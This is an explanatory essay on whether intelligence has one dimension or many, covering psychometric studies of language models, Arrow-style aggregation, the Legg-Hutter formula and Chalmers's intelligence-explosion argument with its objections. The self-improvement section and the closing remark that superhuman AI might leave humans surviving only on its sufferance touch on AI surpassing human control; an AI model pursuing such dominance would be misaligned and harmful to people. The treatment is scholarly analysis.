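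This is higher than in people partly because of the choice of tests. All 12 used text, and none tested spatial ability. Three tests of different areas of knowledge had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were almost the same test. Many of the 12 were also very long, which reduces the effect of luck, and models do not get tired or nervous. But Ilić and Gignac note that even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, since a model may do well because it has already learned similar material.

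Later studies found even stronger factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) reported in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90 per cent across five benchmarks, though only 19 models had scores on all five.

### Why newer models inflate the figure

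Krakauer's 19 models came out over several years in which developers improved almost everything at once. That alone can produce a strong general factor, as four invented models show:

| | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Early model A** | 20 | 30 |
| **Early model B** | 30 | 20 |
| **Late model C** | 70 | 80 |
| **Late model D** | 80 | 70 |

Among models of the same age, the one that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, a correlation of −1. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.92, and the first component captures 96 per cent of the variance. Age differences would also inflate the correlations in a study of children aged 5 to 15, because older children are better at nearly everything. Psychologists avoid this by comparing each child with others of the same age.

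Krakauer made a similar correction by estimating how much each benchmark score rises with release date and analysing what was left. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All the correlations remained positive, so among models of similar age, those that do better on one benchmark still tend to do better on others.

He also divided the models into four periods. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 79 per cent of the variance among models released up to February 2023. That share rose to 92 per cent in the next period, then fell to 80 per cent and to 64 per cent for models released from September 2024 onwards. He takes the decline as a sign that developers stopped building models in the same way and began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering. But the last period contains only four models. In his check with shuffled data,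 the first component would capture at least 64 per cent of the variance among seven models with unrelated scores about one time in twenty, and much more often with four models.

The earlier part of the decline is a little more convincing. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. Specialisation might explain this, but so might easy tests. When most models score close to full marks, the small differences between them are partly luck, and luck on one test does not correlate with luck on another. A second factor was not statistically significant in any of his analyses.

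In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered 96 model configurations scored on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. One model at two effort settings counts as two configurations. The first component captured 79 per cent of the total variance. In a factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the benchmarks share, and 59.6 per cent after a correction for release date. The size of this drop is very uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

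Zhu also tried to predict each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. An average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a model with three factors accounted for 81 per cent. Someone choosing between language models can therefore predict much of the difference in their work scores from one number. With some other prediction methods, the three-factor model lost its small advantage and did worse than the average.

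Model size has a similar effect to age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in model scores is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Developers can predict quite accurately how performance improves as models grow, and Kearns notes that there is no comparable pattern in people. According to Zhu, correcting Kearns's data for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, which is close to the human figure, though that figure comes from very different tests.

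Newer and larger models are better at most things, and correcting for date or size removes this progress along with everything else that changed, so these corrections do not show that the general factor is an illusion. The uncorrected figure is useful for understanding AI as it develops, but the corrected one is better for judging whether models of the same generation differ in one main way or in several.

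The result also depends on the tests. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology. The first component explained only 39 per cent of the variance, or 27 per cent after correcting for model size, and there was evidence of a second dimension.

| Study | Models | Tests | First factor or component | After correction |
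|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% (release date) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 75% of shared variance | 60% (release date) |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% | 27% (size) |

### One population's scale

The general factor in people summarises correlations in how people differ from one another, while the general factor in language models summarises a separate set of correlations, in how models differ from one another. Even if both factors are strong, that doesn't show that there is one quantity, general intelligence, of which models might have more than we do.

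A factor also leaves out abilities that everyone in a population shares. If everyone passes a test, the scores do not vary, so the test cannot correlate with anything. Hou and colleagues tested people and models on stories in which a character has a false belief about where something is. People answered 98 per cent of the main questions correctly and the models 77 per cent. Nearly every adult can understand such stories, so this ability would contribute almost nothing to a human g factor, even though it separates people from many of these models.

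Loadings do not carry over from one population to another either. In the worked example, a high arithmetic score is evidence of a good vocabulary because the two are correlated in people. A pocket calculator has perfect arithmetic and no vocabulary. The formula for g would still produce a number from its scores, but that number would not predict anything about what else the calculator can do.

Language models are far more versatile than calculators, but their abilities also correlate differently from people's. The tasks in *CogBattery* included repeating lists of digits and the Stroop task, which involves naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. Scores on these two tasks had a correlation of 0.44 among models and 0.06 in a comparable group of people. Models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for people. When repeating three digits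 in reverse order, models were correct 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent. The digits stayed in view for the models, so this is not a fair comparison of memory, but a single "digit span" score would hide that models did better in forward order and people in reverse.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in a search game, where players look for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they have already ruled out. People scored 98 per cent when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty without it was remembering. Several models scored close to zero on a hard version with pictures, even when given the full record. Only 11 people took part, and the ten models date from 2025. Newer models may do much better. Of the ten, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to score lower on the same versions of the tasks as people did.

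*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* proposes cutting benchmarks with thousands of questions down to about 60, so that people could reasonably take the same tests as models. Their scores could then be compared directly. But an IQ score is informative about a person because it predicts other abilities, and the comparison would not show that a high benchmark score predicts the same abilities in people and models.

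A strong general factor is also different from broad ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate how well a system performs across many tasks from the idea that one underlying trait explains its performance, and argue that AI researchers should measure only the performance. A system could do well on many tasks by using a separate ability for each. Conversely, if better pocket calculators were faster at addition, multiplication and square roots alike, calculators would have an almost perfect general factor even though none of them could hold a conversation.

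## If intelligence has many dimensions, can one mind surpass another?

Neither the g factor nor its counterpart in language models puts people and machines on a single scale. Kevin Kelly argues on The Technium that no such scale exists. The first of his five objections to superhuman AI is that intelligence has more than one dimension, which he thinks makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

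Kelly rejects the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that rises from small animals through geniuses to superintelligent machines. If it were one, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as octopuses, parrots, gorillas and blue whales by intelligence, and he knows of no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human memory, but it is much worse than we are at other kinds of thinking. Machines have similarly uneven abilities. A search engine stores more than any person can remember, but nobody calls it superhuman, because people do so many other things better. Kelly expects future machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

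In a later post on The Technium, he compares intelligence to a chemical compound. He suggests that it may contain dozens or hundreds of elements, such as spatial awareness and planning, and that nobody yet has a periodic table of them. For now, The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* proposes three broad classes: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the world, and continuous memory and learning.

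### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of this view. They think it makes sense to talk about general intelligence, but not to measure it with a single number. Producing such a number would require dividing all possible tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on each, and choosing a formula to combine the results. The formula might give a low score to any system that fails badly at something important, however well it does elsewhere. Each of these choices has many reasonable options, and no fact about the world determines which is correct.

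Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and the intelligence of AI systems "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above ours with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. An image-recognition program might identify thousands of objects reliably and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think this mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot, whereas on a single scale of intelligence it would suggest that the program was nowhere near our level. Nobody treats our own susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine's high IQ score is weak evidence of its other abilities.

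### The centre fielder

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (Princeton CITP, 2017). He had no firm view on whether intelligence has one dimension or many, but he thought Kelly's conclusion was wrong either way. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so vastly better at the job. Similarly, a mind that was better than another on every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent, however many dimensions there were.

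One mind dominates another if it does everything better. Kelly predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, which means that no machine will dominate us. That forecast may be true, but it would make no sense if "smarter than humans" had no meaning.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodied arguments like Kelly's with at least seven purported proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions. A ladder is longer than a person but lighter, so it may be unclear which is bigger, but a lorry is clearly bigger than both.

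One of Felten's readers objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but not which skills make up intelligence. Kelly raises the same difficulty when he says we have no periodic table of the basic elements of intelligence. But we can compare minds by how well they perform tasks, without knowing those elements. A scout can see that one player catches better than another without knowing how either player's brain judges the flight of a ball.

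Felten expected machines to surpass us on one dimension after another, with no single moment when they became smarter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this process will ever be complete, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from us. Kelly points out that 200 years of industry have not produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task. That comparison is weaker for software, because adding a program to a computer does not add weight that hinders its other tasks. But if people do keep some advantages, machines will not dominate us on every dimension, and we will need another way to judge who is smarter.

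### Three minds without a winner

Suppose we rate three minds on three abilities, with higher numbers for better performance, and then add a fourth mind, D.

| | Mathematics | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **D** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the first three dominates another, since A is the best of them at mathematics, B at language and C at vision. Defining the smarter of two minds as the one that is better at most of the abilities ranks them in a cycle. B beats A on language and vision, A beats C on mathematics and language, and C beats B on mathematics and vision. The same thing can happen when voters choose among three candidates, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

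The weights given to mathematics, language and vision determine whether A, B or C has the highest total. With equal weights, all three tie at 6 points. If mathematics counts double, A wins with 9 points to C's 8 and B's 7. If language counts double, B wins with 9, and if vision does, C wins with 9.

D avoids these problems because it is better than the others at all three abilities. It therefore wins every comparison and has the highest total whatever positive weights we use.

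### Abilities as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble with A, B and C is very general. His theorem is about turning voters' rankings of candidates into one ranking for the whole group. D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent" by treating each dimension as a voter. For intelligence, Arrow's conditions become:

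- **Only order counts.** The method looks at which mind is ahead on each ability, but not how far ahead, and it doesn't compare levels of different abilities.
- **The result is a full ranking.** Any two minds are either equal or in order, and there are no circles.
- **Any profiles are allowed.** The method works for every possible combination of levels.
- **Unanimity.** A mind that is ahead on every ability ranks higher.
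- **Independence.** How two minds compare depends only on their own levels, not on those of any other mind.
- **No dictator.** No single ability decides every comparison in which the minds differ on it.

If there are at least three minds and a finite number of abilities, no method can meet all six conditions. It is easiest to see why for methods that also treat all abilities alike and all minds alike:

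1. B is ahead of A on two abilities out of three, A is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of B on two. The method must treat these three comparisons in the same way.
2. If being ahead on two abilities makes a mind smarter, the result is a circle. If being behind on two makes it smarter, the circle runs the other way. So the method has to call every two-to-one split a tie.
3. Now add a specialist, E, with levels 5, 1 and 0. D is ahead of E on two abilities and behind on one, so they tie. A also ties with E, for the same reason.
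4. If D and A both tie with E, they must tie with each other. But D is ahead of A on every ability, so unanimity requires D to rank higher.

Arrow's theorem is stronger, because it lets some abilities matter more than others as long as no single one decides everything.

Some familiar methods fail in less obvious ways. We could give each mind one point for every rival it beats on each ability. Among A, B and C, this gives A and B three points each. If C then fell to zero on every ability, B would have five points and A four. The method would now rank B above A although neither had changed, which violates independence.

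If all of Arrow's conditions applied to intelligence, we could say that one mind was better than another in some respect, but never that it was more intelligent overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this hard to believe, because people often use words like "healthier" and "more athletic" successfully. They conclude that at least one condition must be wrong for most such words. They briefly consider limiting which ability profiles are allowed, since few people have superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning. This would help less with machines, which often have such uneven profiles. Similar theorems also hold even when some profiles are excluded.

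### Partial rankings and comparable scores

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to give up the full ranking and call one mind smarter than another only when it dominates the other. D then ranks above A, B and C, but those three are not ranked against each other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this leaves too many comparisons unsettled. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other would be one in four for three abilities, one in 512 for ten, and about one in 524,000 for twenty. Positive correlations between abilities, like those behind the g factor, make dominance more common, but it is still rare when there are many abilities.

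A few philosophers would instead accept circular rankings, in which B is smarter than A, A is smarter than C, and C is smarter than B. Most philosophers think that words like "smarter" cannot work this way.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards using information about how far apart the minds are. If only order counted, we could relabel the mathematics levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 10 and 11. A's total would rise to 13, while B and C would stay at 6. Adding levels makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between them mean something, as gaps between temperatures do, and if we can compare a gap in mathematics with a gap in language. When both are true, a weighted total can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

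Multiplying the levels avoids such comparisons, because changing the units for one ability multiplies every mind's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it works only if every ability has a true zero. With this method, A, B and C tie at 6, D scores 64, and the specialist E scores 0. Someone still has to decide how strongly each ability should affect the product.

With either method, many weightings will be reasonable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden treat this as vagueness, like the vagueness about how few hairs make someone bald. If every reasonable weighting ranks one mind above another, that mind is definitely smarter. If reasonable weightings give different rankings, it is indeterminate which mind is smarter.

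This allows clear comparisons even without dominance. Suppose we add a fourth ability, recognising smells, at which A scores 1 and D scores 0. D no longer dominates A, but it still leads by 12 points to 7 when all four abilities count equally. A overtakes D only if smell counts more than six times as much as each of the others, and few people would think that reasonable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that another plausible formula will always give a different number, but it may still rank the two minds in the same order. They seem to accept this when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

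Different abilities may also have different kinds of scale. One reaction time can be twice as long as another. Differences between chess ratings are meaningful, but a rating of 2,000 is not twice as good as one of 1,000. With poems, we may only be able to say which is better. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) discusses a relevant theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya. If groups of dimensions have different kinds of scale and we cannot compare levels across the groups, then conditions much like Arrow's imply that one group alone decides every ranking.

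Hedden and Nebel think it often makes no sense to compare across dimensions, for example to ask whether someone is more courageous than honest. But they reject the theorem's requirement that the overall ranking stay the same whenever we change the numbers in a way that preserves each scale's meaningful information. They think this requirement rests on too strict a view of measurement. If they are right, there is one less reason to think overall comparisons are impossible. However, they do not propose a particular way of making these comparisons, and they doubt that one method would suit every concept.

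### Letting environments vote

Another approach is to compare minds by how well they achieve goals, without first dividing intelligence into abilities. Here an "agent" is anything that chooses actions, and an "environment" is anything that responds with new observations and numerical rewards. A video game is an environment in which the rewards are points. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) counts each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it.

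If there are finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem applies, so the only methods that meet his other conditions rank agents by their reward in a single environment. That would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent, there is another that earns exactly the same reward in that environment by ignoring everything it observes and mechanically repeating the actions the first agent would take there.

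With infinitely many environments, Arrow's result no longer holds. Alexander uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which sorts sets of environments into winning and losing ones according to three rules:

- For any set of environments, either that set wins or all the others together do, but not both.
- A winning set still wins if it gains more members.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

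The last rule prevents circles. If agent A beats B throughout one winning set, and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two sets share, and those environments are enough to win. Majority voting breaks this rule. Among three environments, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but these majorities share only the second environment, which is not a majority. With finitely many environments, the rule always narrows the winning sets down to a single environment, which becomes the dictator. With infinitely many, there need not be a dictator.

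Alexander's method therefore ranks all agents in a consistent order without letting any single environment decide it, but the method has practical drawbacks. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist, but nobody can specify one. Different ultrafilters can also give different rankings. If A does better in the even-numbered environments and B in the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher. Alexander suggests that choosing an ultrafilter implicitly makes many judgements at once, such as how much risk an intelligent agent should take. And because no finite set of environments can decide the ranking, an agent could be the best at every task anyone will ever set and still count as less intelligent than another.

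### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a numerical score. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Its terms mean:

- **π** is the agent, described as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, and **E** is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
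- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in binary digits.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets, which halves with each extra digit.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight because it is usually reasonable to prefer simple explanations. This also avoids the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorems that all problems count equally. A chess computer gets a low score, since it succeeds in very few environments and chess is fairly complex. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out the complexity K of every environment.

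The formula covers every task a computer could pose, and nobody has to weight the tasks one by one. But the pluralist's problem seems to remain, because the weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. The formula requires a particular universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, to act as that language.

Suppose there are just two environments. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the first has 2 digits and the shortest for the second has 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

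| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent P** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| **Agent Q** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, although both agents behave as before. Changing the machine has a limited effect, because a fixed program can translate from one machine's language to the other's. But even a translator only 20 binary digits long could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

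### How much the reference machine matters

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that always does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI, which has the highest score on its own reference machine, scores almost zero on some others.

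AIXI can be made to fail using an environment designed around its first action. This environment never rewards an agent that starts with that action, and gives full reward to any agent that starts differently. If the reference machine is chosen to make this environment so simple that it gets nearly all the weight, AIXI does very badly, while any agent with a different first action does very well.

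Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the method gives no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for very capable agents. If they were right, the rankings of those agents would be mostly the same whichever simple machine was used, just as the reasonable weightings all ranked D and A in the same order. The 2015 results do not rule this out, but they show that the formula cannot rank agents independently of human choices.

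### Why no agent is better at everything

Felten's reply needs no weights, but it does not avoid this problem. Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent is "Pareto optimal" across all computable environments, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

The proof is by contradiction. If a brilliant agent dominated a foolish one, the two would earn different rewards in some environment, so they must act differently in some situation. An environment can lead both agents into that situation, then give full reward forever to an agent that does what the foolish one does and nothing to an agent that does anything else. The foolish agent does better there, so the brilliant agent does not dominate it. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each foolish agent has some that keep it from being dominated.

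On an exam that gives full marks for a blank paper, for example, the best student in the country who answered the questions would do worse than someone who wrote nothing. Such environments can be very simple, so leaving out complicated ones would not restore dominance. D dominates A, B and C because the table has only three columns, and we could always add a fourth in which D does worse.

### Who chooses the tasks?

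One mind can therefore dominate another only on a limited set of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people will be tempted to choose the tasks they are good at. Humans can achieve their goals in only a small range of places, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We cannot sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. A dolphin that judged us on such abilities would be as unfair as we are when we judge other minds by our own skills.

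This is a good reason not to treat human tasks as the measure of intelligence in general. It is a weaker objection to using them to judge whether a machine has surpassed humans, because a list of human tasks favours us. A machine that beat us at the things we care about and do best would have passed a harder test than most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows such a list, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

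Dividing the tasks on the list more finely can also change the result. D's 4 for language might be the average of 6 for writing and 2 for conversation, while B's 3 might be the average of 2 for writing and 4 for conversation. If we list writing and conversation separately, D no longer dominates B. On a detailed enough list, almost no one dominates anyone else. For example, a small child is better than Magnus Carlsen at finding the toys she has hidden. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest.

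The standard also depends on which humans we compare the machine with. A machine with levels of 3, 2 and 2 would dominate A but not B or C. To dominate all three, it would need at least 3 on every ability, because that is the highest level among them on each one, even though none of them has a 3 on every ability.

No single group can be trusted to choose the list of tasks. Developers have an incentive to pick tasks their machines do well, and critics can add a new task whenever a machine masters the old ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many people treated chess as a peak of human intellect until computers mastered it. Agreeing on the tasks before testing would help with both problems, but people would still want different lists for different purposes, since a hospital needs different abilities from a mathematics department.

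Disagreements about which tests to count have limits, because no one would seriously include an exam that rewards blank papers. If a machine outperformed humans on every list of tests that people with different purposes seriously proposed, it would be fair to call it smarter, even if it was worse at a few things. If it did better on some lists and worse on others, there might be no fact about which was smarter overall, and it would be more useful to say what each does better.

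## Can the case for superhuman machines do without a single scale?

Chalmers's extension argument gets only as far as a machine somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent human. To reach superintelligence, he uses Good's idea that a more intelligent machine could design one more intelligent still, and so on. This seems to require a single quantity that rises with each generation, and a pluralist will deny that there is one. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that mentions only particular abilities.

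### Two abilities instead of one scale

The first ability, which he calls G, amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can create systems with more still. The second, H, is an ability we care about, and it rises if G rises far enough. He suggests programming as an example of G and some kind of reasoning as an example of H. If H is scientific reasoning, the argument runs:

1. People can create systems that program better than people do.
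2. Among these systems and their successors, any improvement in programming ability brings at least a proportionate improvement in the ability to create good programmers.
3. A large enough improvement in programming ability will bring scientific reasoning up to any level you care to name.
4. So, absent defeaters, programming and scientific reasoning will both rise far above the human level.

Step 2 is the claim that programming ability "strictly tracks" the ability to create programmers. If one system is 10 per cent better than another at programming, it can create programmers at least 10 per cent better than any the other can create. Step 3 requires only "loose tracking", which means that every level of scientific reasoning is guaranteed by some level of programming ability. Under loose tracking, programming could improve for many generations before scientific reasoning improved at all.

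If each generation programs 10 per cent better than the last, programming ability first exceeds 100 times its original level after 49 generations (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If a hundredfold improvement in science requires a thousandfold improvement in programming, reaching it takes 73 generations.

How long that would take depends on the time between generations. 49 generations would take about half a century at a year each, or about four years at a month each. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that some ways of improving AI are much slower than others. A new chip-making technology can take decades and a better training method can take months, but rewriting the software around a model may take only seconds. He thinks each kind of improvement probably has some minimum time, so progress could become very fast but not infinitely fast. Even a slow series of improvements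 could end far above the human level.

Chalmers has replaced one scale of intelligence with a separate scale for each ability, but the choice of scale still matters. Ord compares two ways of measuring reliability. Suppose three successive programs make one mistake in every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. Each program is ten times better than the one before if we count tasks per mistake, but the gains are tiny and shrinking if we count the share of tasks done correctly, which rises from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Chalmers accepts that rescaling can break his argument, and he requires a measure that fits our intuitions about what counts as a large improvement. Such a measure is easier to find for programming than for intelligence as a whole.

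The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, which is all H has to be.

### Do the gains keep up?

Step 2 is a version of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In its original form, the thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is false, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

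| Generation | Ability if every gain is 10% | Ability if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

In the second case, the total improvement never passes about 21 per cent, however many generations there are. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) also points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still stay below a fixed limit.

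The thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, over the 49 or so generations that a hundredfold improvement takes. But Chalmers admits that the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and that he has no conclusive proof of it.

A teacher in one of his audiences showed with a parody why the thesis needs support. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI designers don't face the same limit, because they can change the system that does the learning as well as what it learns, but that doesn't show that their gains will stay proportionate.

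As evidence, Chalmers says that small differences in design ability can have large effects. The difference between Turing and an average person, in his example, was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that a single case from the early days of computing is weak evidence about later generations, because the easiest discoveries were still available then. He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The version with G and H avoids this confusion because G can be design ability itself. It does not answer Thorstad's further point that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

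### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad also gives general reasons to expect the gains to shrink. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more money and labour into them while research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Thorstad argues that better researchers would not solve this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

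But if AI systems do the research, progress also increases the number of researchers. Ord explains this with a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of progress ∝ L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. The number λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The faster new ideas get harder to find, the higher β is. On a fixed number of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run at once. L is then proportional to A, and the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

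If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If β is 0.9, it takes about 15 per cent more. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, and even when it slows in this model, it does not approach a ceiling, unlike in the 21 per cent example. But the model assumes a simple formula that may stop applying at high levels. It also describes more AI researchers working at once, not better ones, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

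More labour and greater speed could still matter a lot. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks this being would be many levels beyond us, even if its methods of thinking were close to the best possible.

Thorstad also objects that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves its odds exponentially. This weakens the evidence from games, but it does not show that odds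 are the better measure, and the evidence from weather forecasting needs a separate answer.

The objection about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. If a tenth of the time needed to create a better system goes on steps that AI cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, even if AI makes the other steps almost instantaneous. Building chip factories and generating electricity, for example, may be hard to speed up. Thorstad adds that limited resources and the laws of physics will eventually stop any such process, and that an extraordinary prediction requires extraordinary evidence.

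These objections are strong reasons to doubt a rapid rise to a level hundreds of times above ours, but much weaker reasons to doubt that machines could moderately surpass us. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may be no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Even the series in which each gain is half the previous one ends 21 per cent above its start, so if it started just above the best human, it would stay above that person's level.

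### When programming runs ahead

Chalmers recognises that even if step 2 is true and programming ability increases greatly, other abilities might not increase with it. He calls this a correlation obstacle. A machine might become thousands of times better at programming without becoming much better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace.

On the single-scale view, this would be surprising, because a large rise in one ability would normally signal a rise in the rest. A pluralist has no such reason to expect abilities to rise together. Each choice of H needs its own evidence, and the correlations among today's language models may not hold for their distant successors. Pluralism therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it divides one prediction about intelligence into many about particular abilities, some of which may be true and others false.

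Ord argues that much recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance on other tasks may stop improving even with unlimited computing power. He concludes that a system's measured efficiency could rise without limit while it still failed to surpass people on some tasks.

Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. The best chess programs play better than the people who wrote them. Similarly, a machine with no talent for diplomacy might build another machine that had it. This makes the obstacle smaller, but the first machine would still need some way to tell good diplomacy from bad.

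Pluralism also raises a doubt about G itself. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, quotes Walsh's objection that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Someone can be an excellent programmer without being able to invent a better way for machines to learn. Creating better AI may take programming, mathematical insight, good judgement about which experiments to run, and the experiments themselves. If so, programming ability alone would not amplify itself, and the whole mixture would have to improve together. Chalmers allows for several abilities that amplify one another, but each added ability is another possible bottleneck.

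### Did we need to beat chimpanzees at everything?

A machine might be worse than people at many things and still surpass us in the ways that matter most. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kevin Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" would therefore be meaningless. Russell thinks this would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

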